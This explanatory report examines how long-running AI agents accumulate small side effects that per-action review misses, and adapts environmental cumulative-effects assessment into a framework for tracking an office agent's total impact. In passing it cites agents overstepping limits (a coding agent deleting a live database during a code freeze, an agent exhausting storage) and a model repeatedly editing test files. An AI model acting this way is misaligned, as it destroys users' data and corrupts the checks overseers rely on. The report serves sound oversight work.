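# Measuring slowly accumulating side effects of long-running deployed AI agents

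## Why checking each action misses harm that builds up

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to edit files, update databases, send messages or run code. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots. An agent can change someone's records directly, whereas a chatbot's answer changes nothing until a person acts on it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a system that has lasting objectives, plans over several steps and affects outside systems, while a model that answers single prompts keeps no goal and doesn't act directly on anything outside itself.

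A persistent agent keeps its memory, files or conversation from one task to the next. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) lists the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex and the personal assistants OpenClaw and Hermes Agent as examples. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) covers agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Persistence is useful because an assistant that remembers where the supplier invoices are doesn't have to look for them again, but it also means that an early mistake can carry over into later work.

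A side effect is a change that an agent causes and that was not part of the request. For example, an agent asked to correct a supplier's phone number might do so but leave a second, outdated entry for that supplier in the contact list. By itself, the extra entry is at most a nuisance. An accumulating side effect is a harm that becomes material only when many small actions add up or interact. Qi and colleagues describe, but do not measure, a similar risk of long-running agents: harm that arrives late and is hard to attribute, such as gradual financial loss or creeping policy violations.

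A hypothetical office agent works in a company's ledger, contact list and shared files. It does 500 tasks a day, every day, or 182,500 a year. A reviewer, either a person or another program, checks each action and decides whether it is harmful enough to stop. All figures for this agent illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of how often real agents make mistakes.

### Four ways small effects build up

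*Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Noble, 2010) reviews cumulative effects assessment, the practice of judging a project's environmental effects together with those of other past, present and future activities. It lists several types of accumulated effect, including effects that add up in equal steps, effects that grow with each step, and effects that stay invisible up to a threshold. It also notes that pressures can interact, so that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. An AI agent's changes to an office's records can accumulate in all of these ways.

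The simplest way harm builds up is by addition. If the office agent does 500 tasks a day and leaves one stray record per hundred, it leaves 5 a day and 1,825 a year. In a contact list with 4,000 genuine entries, strays would then make up almost a third of the list. Each stray is no worse than the one before it, so a reviewer who approves the first has no reason to stop the last. But if the staff find and delete 1 per cent of the existing strays each day, the number levels off near 500, when they delete as many each day as the agent creates. The same error rate can therefore produce a stable number of strays or a growing one, depending on how fast they are removed.

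Errors compound when later work copies them. If ten invoices carry a wrong payment term and the agent uses old invoices as patterns for new ones, the number of faulty invoices might grow by 10 per cent a week. At that rate there would be about 119 after half a year and about 1,420 after a full year. More than nine tenths of the damage would occur in the second half, so an inspection at six months would badly understate the year's total. Growth of this kind slows once most of the documents available for copying are already faulty. Froger and colleagues observed this mechanism in a simulated smartphone environment, where an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and later tasks reused it along with its hidden assumption. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed stopping point succeeded 77.2 per cent of the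 time, compared with 86.7 per cent for scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may account for part of the gap.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause damage together. In March the office agent gives every contact labelled "supplier" access to a shared folder, which at that time holds only delivery schedules. In May, while tidying up, it moves a payroll file into the folder, exposing it to the suppliers. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes a similar case on a shorter timescale, in which a banking agent may legitimately read transaction records and may legitimately send email, but leaks sensitive data when it does one after the other. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of changes, since twice as many changes make roughly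 four times as many pairs. A year's 1,825 stray changes form about 1.66 million pairs, and if only one pair in 100,000 is harmful, about 17 pairs are harmful.

Whether a reviewer catches such cases depends on what they know. A reviewer who looked up the folder's sharing settings in May would stop the payroll file from going in, but one who compared the move only with the request to tidy up would not. There is some evidence that the problem is common in adverse conditions. In *SABER* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for coding agents, harm emerged from a sequence of individually plausible actions in 21.0 per cent of effective runs on average, ranging from 5.7 to 37.6 per cent across models. The highest rates came from tasks involving unauthorised access, outbound network traffic and leaks of information, so they are a poor guide to routine bookkeeping.

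Lastly, small changes can add up until a quantity crosses a limit. Suppose the office agent leaves a temporary file of 2 megabytes after every task, which comes to 1 gigabyte a day, on a shared drive with 300 gigabytes free. Nobody notices until day 300, when the drive is full and nobody in the company can save a document. The file that fills the drive is the same size as the first, and deleting it alone would not fix the problem. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, recorded a faster case in which an agent used up all the available storage within a single task to push its work forward and risked a system crash.

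Real cases will often mix these forms. For example, if the contacts script that stops at 130 records reads a list of 100 genuine suppliers, and the agent adds one stray entry a day, the script returns the complete list for 30 days. From day 31 it leaves out entries, possibly including genuine suppliers, without showing an error message.

### Why a size limit on each action does not limit the total

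Suppose the reviewer passes every action whose own harm is below a fixed amount *t*. If harms add, the total after *n* actions can be anything below *n* × *t*. This limit rises as long as the agent keeps acting, so the total harm has no fixed maximum. With a threshold of $10, the office agent could cause almost $1,825,000 of damage in a year without one action failing review. A threshold of $1 reduces that to $182,500, but the permitted total still grows steadily, and few reviewers could tell a harm of 90 cents from a harm of $1.10.

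Even this loose ceiling of *n* × *t* assumes that harms add. When actions interact, two changes that are harmless on their own can together cause a large loss that exceeds the ceiling, even though both would pass a threshold of zero.

A large total harm can be acceptable if each task's benefit exceeds its harm. An agent that causes $9 of damage and saves $50 on every task is worth running all year, however large the total damage becomes. But this holds only if the total harm equals the sum of the separate harms, and if the people harmed also get the benefit or are at least compensated. The first condition fails when harms compound, interact or run into a limit. The second fails when, for example, the agent saves the sales team time but leaves a mess in a ledger that the accounts team has to reconcile.

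A budget limits the total harm when harm adds up across actions. The reviewer keeps a running total of all harm, including amounts too small to justify stopping an action, and intervenes when the total reaches a set limit. A check that returns only "pass" or "fail" cannot provide this total because it discards the small amounts. The problem is therefore partly one of record-keeping, which stricter review of single actions does not fix.

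*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about agents that break a safety rule given many turns earlier. At each step of a run that has been safe so far, there is some chance that the next step breaks the rule. If these chances do not shrink quickly enough (formally, if they stay above a sequence of positive numbers whose sum is infinite), a violation becomes almost certain in the long run. Any constant chance above zero meets this condition, however small it is. For the office agent, an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 per task gives about an 84 per cent chance of at least one violation within a year. The theorem covers a single event that is bad by itself, not a sum of small harms, but in both cases a rate that looks negligible for one task may not be negligible over a year.

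### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn of Cornell University gave the general problem its best-known name in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), which reproduces passages from the essay, the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, bus or air when they could. The line earned too little to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959. The closure dismayed commuters who had helped cause it by choosing other transport.

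In Kahn's example, a traveller choosing between the car and the train for one trip assumes that the train will still be there next week. The assumption is reasonable each time, because no single ticket determines whether the line survives. But the railway decides whether to keep the line open based on total ticket sales. In Kahn's notation, a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and the market turns this into a decision *X* equal to 100*x*, though the same hundred people might not have voted for *X* if asked. To find out, Kahn proposed asking each resident how much they would pledge per year to keep the service, and comparing the answer with what they actually spent on tickets. If the pledges are higher, the loss of the line was a market failure.

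The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to the environment in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). He argued that big decisions often result from an accumulation of small ones, without the central question ever reaching anyone with the authority to answer it. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, though nobody had planned the overall loss. The Florida Everglades suffered as people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water one by one. Together, these additions reduced the flow of surface water into the national park, worsened droughts and encouraged destructive fires. Odum also traced the polluted air of the Los Angeles basin in the 1940s and 1950s to thousands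 of separate decisions to add a factory or a family car.

Odum also argued that the pattern persists because planners find it easier, and politically safer, to rule on a single tract of land than to set a policy for a whole coast, and because scientists win grants and tenure by solving small problems quickly. He observed that even stronger authorities at the top, the obvious remedy, often leave the decision to lower levels by default. His two-page article argues from examples, and he offers no survey to support his conjecture that the public would have chosen to keep the marshes.

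Formal checks can still miss harm that builds up if they assess each case separately. Noble describes roughly 1,900 square kilometres of prairie and sand dunes in southwest Saskatchewan with about 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. Only five proposals there went through a full environmental assessment. Each assessment found no significant impact, and none discussed cumulative effects.

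Accumulated effects should be easier to track for the office agent than for Kahn's travellers. The travellers were thousands of separate people with no common record of their choices, while one company runs the agent and can log everything it does. But someone still has to add up the small decisions in the log. A large total isn't always a harm under Kahn's test, since some communities, if asked, might have let the train go. Someone therefore has to ask whether 1,825 stray records a year matter as a total.

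### What the problem is not

Checking individual actions is the right tool when a single command does all the harm. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) recounts reports that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change anything, affecting records for more than 1,200 executives and companies. Even harm of this kind can be hard to catch. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit that flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and a simple text-pattern scan missed 77 per cent of them. Still, someone who reads the full record of such a run can identify the action that did the damage, whereas no single action accounts for the 1,825 stray records.

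Side effects can also accumulate without an attacker. The office agent's stray records, for example, come from ordinary work for honest colleagues. An attacker may also lead an agent towards harm in stages, as in the benchmark by Bisconti and colleagues, where a simulated user asks for harmless edits first and makes a risky request later. In that case, someone intends the harm, and the danger lies in one of the requests.

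Side effects are hardest to distinguish from a decline in how well the agent does its job. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis over long sessions, found that agents took fewer steps as tasks progressed, and that their failures were mainly errors of the kind that cascade from earlier work or involve lost context or a wrong picture of the current state. If the office agent gives a manager a wrong quarterly total and the manager notices and asks again, the company loses only some time. The decline becomes a side effect when the errors stay in other people's records. If the agent posts the wrong total to the ledger, the payroll clerk and the auditor will both rely on a figure that neither requested.

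Froger and colleagues found that in long coding sessions, the model DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing test files, the programs developers use to check whether code works, 542 times, compared with 56 times when it did the same tasks in isolation. The benchmark restores the project's files before each new task, so those edits disappeared. In a live project they would remain, and other developers would keep checking their code against the altered tests.

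## Choosing what to protect, over what period and up to what limit

Before anyone can add up an agent's small effects, they have to decide which effects matter, how far back and forward to count, and how large a total is acceptable. Environmental assessors have faced the same decisions since the early 1970s. According to *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, a guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment, agencies handling many similar permit applications at once realised they had to consider them together. By 1979, US regulations stated that cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time".

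Official guidance divides cumulative effects assessment (CEA) into different numbers of steps. The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2026), which covers England and Wales, has four stages and notes that no single industry standard exists. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023) has five, and IFC's *Cumulative Impact Assessment and Management* (2013), a handbook from the World Bank's private-sector lender, has six. The content is much the same:

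1. Choose the valued components, which are the things to protect, and an indicator for each, which is a measurable quantity that stands for its condition.
2. Set boundaries in space and time.
3. List the other activities that affect the same components.
4. Gather data on each component's condition and trend.
5. Estimate the combined effect.
6. Compare it with a limit, and reduce the effect if necessary.
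7. Plan follow-up.

Assessors often carry out these steps badly, but the logic suits an office agent whose effects are small and numerous.

### Starting from the thing affected

An ordinary environmental assessment starts from a project and lists its effects. An assessment can instead start from the thing affected, such as a river or a herd, and count every pressure on it. *Practical Guide for Cumulative Impact Assessment and Management* (Páez Zamora, Quintero and Scott-Brown, 2022) calls these the project and planner perspectives. A planner asks how all the projects in an area will together affect a chosen set of components, while a developer asks how other projects might worsen conditions around their own project.

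The office agent's contact list shows why the starting point matters. As before, the agent adds 5 strays a day to 4,000 genuine entries, and staff delete 1 per cent of the existing strays daily. Now suppose that a program that imports enquiries from the website adds another 4 a day, that the sales staff add 2 by hand, and that the company has decided that strays may make up at most 15 per cent of the list. (All these figures are illustrative.) Each source by itself would pass:

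| Source | Strays added per day | Level at which strays settle | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | 2 | 200 | 4.8% |
| Import program | 4 | 400 | 9.1% |
| Office agent | 5 | 500 | 11.1% |
| All three | 11 | 1,100 | 21.6% |

If reviewers assessed the three sources separately, they would find each one acceptable and miss that the list is well over the limit. For this reason, the Planning Inspectorate tells developers to keep individually insignificant effects in the assessment.

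IAIA's *Cumulative Effects Assessment*, a two-page 2017 guide by Noble and four colleagues, warns against the related mistake of judging a project's effects in comparison with those of other activities, rather than in addition to them. The team that runs the office agent, the sales staff and the team that runs the import program could each truthfully say that most of the strays come from somewhere else.

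Official procedures adopt the planner's perspective only in part. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (2018), which the 2023 framework still recommends for technical detail, has the developer first examine the project alone, then carry forward the components on which some effect remains after mitigation, however small. This is reasonable for a mining company, which doesn't control the neighbouring mine. But the company that uses the office agent also employs the sales staff and chose the import program, so it can take the planner's perspective from the start and choose what to protect before it lists what the agent does.

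### Components and indicators

A component can be broad or narrow. In an example from the Canadian guidance, an assessor could define vegetation as all land plants, as forests, or as one rare species. A broad component is less likely to leave something out, but the average can hide damage to a small part of it. In another Canadian example, a project takes a small part of a region's deer habitat. The deer population is safe, but the people who hunt there lose their hunting ground, so the assessor drops "deer" as a component and keeps "deer hunting". Similarly, a ledger can be accurate overall while one supplier's account is full of mistakes.

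IAIA recommends choosing components together with the people affected, and accepts that they will disagree because the choice depends on what they value. In an office, the sales manager might not think of ledger accuracy and the accounts clerk might not think of how many messages the sales staff receive, but asking both takes little effort. The Canadian guidance adds that a lack of ready data is not a reason to leave a component out, which matters for components such as staff skill that no log records.

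Indicators can fail without anyone noticing. The Canadian agency describes a bird whose population is falling because it is losing habitat in another country, even though its local habitat is in good condition. An assessor who measures only local habitat would drop the bird from the assessment too early. An office would make a similar mistake if it measured ledger accuracy by the number of corrections staff make. If staff become too busy to check, corrections fall while errors rise. Checking a random sample of entries against the original invoices avoids this problem but takes more work.

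The same guidance describes stress indicators, such as kilometres of road per square kilometre, which measure the pressure on a component rather than its condition. They are often easier to collect. For example, counting the messages an agent sends is easier than finding out whether people still read them. But a stress indicator is useful only if somebody has shown that it tracks the component's condition.

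### Boundaries in space and time

A wide boundary can make an effect look trivial, and a narrow one can exaggerate it. The Canadian guidance calls these "a small drop in a large bucket" and "a large drop in a small bucket". If the office agent makes 40 wrong entries in a ledger of 40,000, the error rate is 0.1 per cent. If all 40 are in one supplier's account of 400 entries, the rate in that account is 10 per cent. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only the first would hide the concentration of errors in that supplier's account.

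The Canadian agency recommends drawing the boundary around the component and generally advises against drawing it around the activities, because that can miss other pressures on the component. Its example is a caribou herd that ranges over 5,000 square kilometres. A project destroys habitat within 3 kilometres of its site in the south of the range, while other companies cut roads and survey lines in the north, and somebody proposes an airport just outside the range. The assessor should study the whole range and include the airport's noise wherever it reaches the herd. For the ledger, this means covering every account, including those the agent never opens, and counting errors that arrive through the bank's data feed.

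Boundaries in time follow the same principle. The Canadian guidance describes a reservoir that will raise mercury levels in fish downstream of an old pulp mill. The mill ran for 50 years and closed 25 years ago, but its mercury may still be in the fish, so the assessment covers the past 75 years. It also covers the next 30 years, by which time the mercury is expected to fall to a safe level. In an office, a wrong payment term can still have effects well after the company switches off the agent that wrote it, so the forward boundary should be the date when those effects end.

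A long period also has drawbacks. Old records may be missing, and forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go. When data for the ideal period do not exist, the Canadian guidance allows a shorter period or an estimate from similar places. Deciding how far back to look is separate from deciding which past state to use as the baseline, and choosing a baseline raises other problems.

### Other sources of change

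The Planning Inspectorate has developers make a long list of other projects whose effects might overlap with those of their own project, then shorten it using stated criteria. Developers should record why they left a project out, and should not limit the search to projects of the same type. An offshore wind farm's list, for example, should include other licensed activities at sea. Developers also grade future projects by how certain they are, from those already under construction to those that appear only in a development plan. The Canadian guidance also covers development that the project itself would cause, such as housing near a new mine.

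The list for the office agent would include staff, other agents, imports, software updates and changes the company has scheduled, such as a move to new accounting software. The counterpart of induced development might be a second agent that the company buys because the first one has already organised the files. The second agent would then read and copy the first one's mistakes.

The assessor also needs to know how a component's condition is changing, since IAIA warns that a snapshot of its present condition is not enough. A contact list with 400 strays might have had 400 for years, or only 100 last spring. In the second case, the list is on course to become a problem even if the agent adds none.

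Adding up the effects of several sources is simple when the effects are separate, but the Canadian guidance describes two ways in which one source can hide another. Effects can offset each other, for example when a mine's waste reduces a fish population and a power plant's warm water increases it. A large effect can also mask a small one until the large source stops. If the import program created 200 duplicates a day, nobody would notice the agent's 5 until the company fixed the program. The agency suggests comparing the predicted future with and without the project, and giving a range of results when the assumptions are very uncertain.

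### Setting the limit

Canada's limit on disturbance to boreal caribou range is a rare example of an official ceiling on a total. According to a Government of Canada (2024) document on Quebec's herds, disturbance should affect at most 35 per cent of a herd's range, because above that level the herd's chance of sustaining itself falls below 60 per cent. The limit is based on data from 24 study areas. The Government of Canada's *Science summary* explains that researchers compared the survival of calves into the herd with the share of land disturbed by people or fire. They included a 500-metre margin around human disturbance and counted overlapping areas once.

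The data showed that fewer calves survived where there was more disturbance, but to set the limit the government had to decide how much risk to accept. *Understanding Disturbance Thresholds and Opportunities to Achieve Better Outcomes for Boreal Caribou* (2022) therefore calls the limit a risk-based management threshold informed by science. Someone who wanted a 90 per cent chance of survival could use the same data to argue for a stricter limit.

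A single limit also fits some cases badly. *Science to inform policy* modelled two herds and found that one would need at least 68 per cent of its range undisturbed, slightly more than the standard 65 per cent. The other, in northern Saskatchewan, could sustain itself with 40 per cent undisturbed where fire caused most of the disturbance, but could become vulnerable if human disturbance rose to 8 or 9 per cent. The government now requires 40 per cent there. The Saskatchewan result also suggests that totals can mislead, since a hectare cleared by people may do more harm than a hectare burnt. Similarly, a stray contact that other programs copy may do more harm than one that nobody uses.

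Some governments avoid fixed limits. The Government of British Columbia's *Cumulative Effects Framework* supports the assessment of total effects but is explicitly not a tool for setting development thresholds. Officials are therefore free to weigh each case, but the framework doesn't require them to act when effects reach a particular total.

A company with an office agent has to decide who sets each limit. A legal limit binds everyone and is hard to relax for convenience, but the law may not set one, and a legal limit has to fit many different companies. Experts can adapt a limit to the case. An auditor, for example, is well placed to judge how many wrong entries make a ledger unreliable, but has no special insight into how many unnecessary messages a salesperson should put up with. The people affected know more about that, though they may ask for a limit of zero when somebody else gets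 the benefit, or get used to a slow decline and stop complaining.

The company also has to choose between limiting the rate of change and limiting the total. People usually care about the total, but a rate is easier to check early. If all sources together add *r* strays a day and staff remove a fraction *d* of the existing strays each day, the number settles at *r*/*d*. To keep the number below a limit *L*, the company must keep *r* below *d* × *L*. The 15 per cent limit allows about 705 strays in the contact list, so if staff remove 1 per cent of the strays each day, the sources can together add about 7 a day. At present they add 11. If staff stop cleaning up, any constant rate of additions will eventually push the total past the limit, and at 11 a day a clean list would pass it on day 65.

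Removing either the agent's strays or the import program's would bring the list under the 15 per cent limit, so the limit is no basis for choosing between them. The easier fix is probably the better one, even if the agent is the larger source.

### The office agent's table

The steps come from the environmental guidance above, none of which covers AI agents. Applying them to an office agent is this report's own proposal, as are the components, indicators, periods and limits in the table below. The numbers are illustrative and, unlike the caribou limit, are not based on field data.

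| Valued component | Indicator | Boundary in space | Period | Other sources of change | Limit, and who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the ledger | Wrong entries per 1,000, from 200 random entries checked each month and pooled over a year; extra checks on large accounts | All accounts, with large suppliers also counted separately | From two years before the agent arrived until auditors have checked its last year of work | Accounts staff, bank feed, software updates | 5 per 1,000 overall and 20 per 1,000 in any large account; auditor, or the law if stricter |
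| Accuracy of the contact list | Stray entries as a share of all entries | Whole list | From one year before the agent arrived until its strays are gone | Sales staff, import program | 15% of the list; staff who use it |
| Readability of shared files | Median time a colleague needs to find a given fact in a sample of files | All shared folders, including those the agent doesn't use | From one year before the agent arrived for as long as the files remain in use | Staff, other agents, changes of file format | 3 minutes; staff who use the files |
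| Attention of staff | Automated messages per person per day that needed no action | Each person, across email and chat | From three months before the agent arrived until it stops sending messages | Other agents, calendar and software alerts | 10 a day for any one person; the recipients |
| Staff skill | Share of accounts staff who can close the month's books without the agent, tested twice a year | Accounts team | From before the agent arrived until two years after the company withdraws it | Staff turnover, training, other software | At least three quarters of the team; managers and staff together |

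The ledger sample has to be large enough to show whether the error rate is above the limit. At exactly 5 errors per 1,000, a monthly check of 200 entries would find one error on average, but often none or two by chance. A year's 2,400 entries would contain about 12 errors at the limit and about 24 at twice the limit, a difference that is much easier to see, though it takes longer to get the answer.

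Attention has a limit per day because it mostly renews each day. Yesterday's ten useless messages matter less than today's, unless people have learned to ignore the sender. They may then miss a message that needs an answer, and a count of messages would not reveal this. The company could check for it by occasionally measuring how long people take to reply to messages that need action.

Skill is the hardest row to measure. Testing twice a year takes people away from their work, and the results are crude for a small team because one resignation in a team of four can move the share by 25 percentage points. The other components could also improve while skill gets worse, since a very accurate agent leaves the staff little reason to practise. The table doesn't combine the rows into one score, so a tidy contact list can't offset the loss of the team's ability to close the books.

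Follow-up means checking whether the estimates were right and whether the remedies worked. IAIA recommends a long-term plan that assigns clear responsibilities. When a remedy is outside a developer's control, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada requires the developer to identify who has the authority to act. The team that runs the office agent may not be able to change the import program, so each row needs an owner who has authority over all the sources, or at least has access to someone who does. The owner also needs a rule for when a change in an indicator is large enough to raise an alarm.

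The assessment also goes out of date. The Planning Inspectorate asks developers to state a cut-off date, after which new projects nearby may require further assessment. The office where an agent works can change faster than a landscape. A new version of the underlying model, access to another database or a second agent would each be a reason to revise the table.

Follow-up can't replace the earlier steps. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency says that promising adaptive management, the practice of adjusting remedies as results come in, doesn't remove the need for enough information at the start. If the company first tests its accounts staff two years after the agent arrives and finds that nobody can close the books, it won't know whether they ever could, and it may have nobody left to teach them.

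## Where cumulative effects assessment has failed

Canada made cumulative effects assessment compulsory in federal environmental reviews in 1995. Two Canadian specialists, Duinker and Greig, concluded in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006) that the assessments were "doing more damage than good". They worried that people might believe somebody was looking after a river or a herd when nobody was. A company runs the same risk if it does a poor job of adding up its office agent's side effects.

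Duinker and Greig's article rests on about two decades of research, teaching and consulting. They state that it is not a formal review of cases, and they give few examples of bad practice. But readers can check many of their complaints against later audits, a study of mining permits and a long court case.

### Six problems in Canadian practice

Several of the six problems that Duinker and Greig describe arise because the law makes cumulative effects assessment part of the review of a single project. The developer of a power station has to estimate the effects of other companies' plans, some of which are vague or secret. Assessors of the Cheviot mine in Alberta could not obtain other developers' plans, did not want to invent them, and seemed unable to go further.

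The developer also wants a permit. Duinker and Greig accept that many developers care about the environment, but when margins are tight, developers do little more than the regulator demands. A developer can fairly object to paying for a study of a neighbour's future mine.

Assessors seldom know how much pressure a component can take before it changes abruptly. Without a known threshold, they may have to assume there is none, or that harm rises linearly with pressure. The collapse of the north Atlantic cod fishery shows how wrong these assumptions can be. Asking the public to choose a limit works for social questions, but it can't reveal how much fishing a cod population will survive. Setting Canada's caribou limit took far more data than one developer could gather.

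Assessors usually write the ordinary assessment first and add a chapter on cumulative effects at the end. Duinker and Greig show what this can miss with a hypothetical stream whose fish show no effect until users withdraw more than 70 per cent of the flow. One project takes 40 per cent and another takes 35. Each is harmless alone, but together they take 75 per cent and devastate the fish. If assessors consider cumulative effects only for projects that do significant harm by themselves, they will approve both.

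Duinker and Greig also think most practitioners don't understand cumulative effects well enough to analyse them. They recommend quantitative models of how a component responds to everything that acts on it. They criticise lists of types of effect (additive, synergistic and so on), including one of their own, because such lists make cumulative effects look like a special kind of effect, when the task is to add up all the pressures. The criticism is fair, but knowing that errors compound still helps an office because it is a reason to inspect early.

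Finally, assessors look only a few years ahead, consider too few other activities, and settle on one "most likely" future. Duinker and Greig recommend comparing several possible futures, because nobody can say with confidence which is likely.

### What the audits counted

In the United States, agencies write a short environmental assessment to decide whether a project needs a full environmental impact statement. If this assessment leaves out cumulative effects, the agency may never examine them. In *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, McCold and Holman (1995) examined 89 assessments from the US government's official journal for January to June 1992. Only 35 (39 per cent) mentioned cumulative impacts.

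Many of those 35 did little more than mention them. Eight stated without evidence that there were none, and five identified possible impacts but dismissed them without analysis. Eighteen listed other activities that might add to the effects, but only activities of a similar type, usually ones that the same agency managed. An agency in charge of forests might, for example, list other logging and leave out a new road. (Some documents fell into more than one group.)

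Burris, Knox and colleagues (1997), in *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments*, found the term "cumulative impacts" in 14 of 30 assessments, usually without clear boundaries in space or time. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* (1997) reviewed 33 impact statements, which are more detailed than assessments, and reported improvement since 1990 but continuing gaps. Both samples are small and old. Failing to mention cumulative impacts also doesn't prove that a project did harm, and some projects may have had no others nearby whose effects needed to be included.

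Recent assessors mention cumulative effects more readily, but often still don't analyse them. *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (2026) examined decisions that the federal Bureau of Land Management made in Alaska and Colorado before 2020. The bureau's staff frequently considered cumulative effects but rarely stated their methods, scope or sources.

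The most detailed scores come from British waters. Hague and colleagues (2022), in *Same Space, Different Standards*, graded 93 assessments of effects on marine mammals, written between 2009 and 2019, against 13 criteria. They rated 75 per cent as weak or very weak. Only four were very strong, all for large offshore wind farms. Other findings show where the work was missing:

- 63 per cent of the assessments did not state what period they covered, and 43 per cent did not state what area.
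- 49 per cent did not consider the project's effects in combination with those of other activities, which is the purpose of the exercise.
- 71 per cent judged significance by professional opinion alone.
- 16 per cent discussed how different pressures might interact, but none formally assessed it.

The assessors in this sample considered possible sources of disturbance 426 times and dropped them half the time. One reason was that an effect seemed insignificant on its own, which is the mistake in the stream example.

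Scores rose over the decade in five industries, including wind, wave and tidal power, but not in fish farming or in oil and gas. Hague and colleagues caution that regulators often ask less of small projects, so a weak assessment may still have met the rules. Assessments for fish farms spent about a sixth of a page on cumulative effects on average, compared with 24 pages for large wind farms. That may be reasonable for one fish farm, but it leaves unclear who considers the combined effects of all the fish farms on a coast.

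*Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Blakley and Russell, 2019) reviewed 171 academic papers published between 2008 and 2018 and concluded that the concept was still poorly understood and that practitioners in many parts of the world needed clearer legal guidance. The review covered English-language papers about the practice, not the assessments themselves, and it notes that good practical work often never reaches a journal. It is therefore good evidence that scholars remained dissatisfied, but it can't show what share of assessments failed.

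### How small projects escape scrutiny

Most regulators match the depth of an assessment to the size of the project. Between 2005 and 2020, Yukon, in Canada, completed 3,060 assessments of small projects and 7 screenings of large ones. In Canada's federal system, according to Noble, about 99 per cent of assessments were screenings, which there are the most basic kind. Studying every access road as thoroughly as a mine would be wasteful, but if only a handful of projects are studied thoroughly, most of the cumulative effect may come from projects that received a brief assessment or none.

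In an example Noble gives, Saskatchewan allowed its highways ministry in 2007 to add a second carriageway along about 110 kilometres of highway without any environmental assessment, because officials expected standard precautions to prevent significant harm. A researcher later found that more than 120 wetlands lay wholly or partly inside the construction zone.

Small projects can also grow after approval. *Mining, Caribou, and Impact Assessment in Unceded Kaska Dena Territory, Yukon* (Cameron and Doyle, 2026) examines 92 assessments from 2006 to 2024, covering 90 exploration projects and two mines in an area with 11 caribou herds. It reports project splitting in 40 of the assessments (43 per cent), where a company divides one development into separately assessed parts or greatly enlarges it through amendments. At a property called Keg, the first approval covered 11 square kilometres. The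 company immediately applied to add 589 more and received approval.

At another property, 3 Aces, the company got permission for 5 kilometres of new road in 2011, 15 in 2015 and another 30 in 2016. The assessors accepted the 15 kilometres because they thought people would stay off roads that were across a river from the public road and partly hidden from view. They then approved a bridge over the river, and nobody assessed the roads and the bridge together.

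The Yukon Environmental and Socio-economic Assessment Board (YESAB), which carries out these reviews, considers cumulative effects when it judges a project's own effects, but can't recommend for or against a project on the basis of a separate finding about cumulative effects (YESAB, 2020). Even within this limit, its assessors left out nearby projects they could have known about. In 2014, they calculated that one exploration site covered 0.002 per cent of a mapped caribou area. Cameron and Doyle redrew the map with government data and found several active exploration projects and a mine in the same area.

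The board recommended approval for 88 of the 92 projects, and the Yukon government approved every project it decided on. These figures somewhat overstate how easy approval was, because Cameron and Doyle excluded applications that companies withdrew before the board finished its report. Two companies also withdrew after the board recommended rejection, then applied again. Cameron and Doyle openly criticise the system, and Kaska organisations reviewed their findings. Still, the assessments are public, so others can check the count of split projects.

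A high approval rate would matter less if the measures to reduce harm worked. The board expected significant harm to caribou from 97 per cent of the projects it found to overlap with caribou habitat, but it recommended nearly all of them because it thought companies could reduce the harm enough. According to Cameron and Doyle, the board acknowledges that there is no evidence that these measures work, and it has repeatedly asked the government to address this.

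### Yahey v British Columbia

The Blueberry River First Nations are an Indigenous community in northeastern British Columbia whose ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty promised them the right to hunt, trap and fish, except on tracts that the government might take up "from time to time" for settlement, mining, logging and other purposes. The exception lets the government use any particular tract, but if it takes up enough of them, the right becomes useless.

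The province permitted oil and gas wells, logging, mines, dams and roads over several decades. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) list about 1,500 kilometres of pipelines, 9,400 kilometres of seismic lines (strips cleared to search for oil and gas) and almost 300 logging blocks among the disturbances. Giltrow (2022), one of Blueberry's lawyers, recounts in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* that Blueberry had warned the government about the accumulating effects for more than 20 years.

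Blueberry sued in March 2015. *Tipping Points* (Smith and Jones, 2021), a commentary from an environmental law group that welcomed the eventual ruling, describes the proceedings. Blueberry first asked the court to stop the auction of several timber licences. The judge refused, partly because he thought it wrong to handle the matter project by project. Blueberry then asked for a much broader halt to development, and the court refused that too, after weighing the disruption to each side. The province kept issuing permits during the case, and the trial took more than 160 days.

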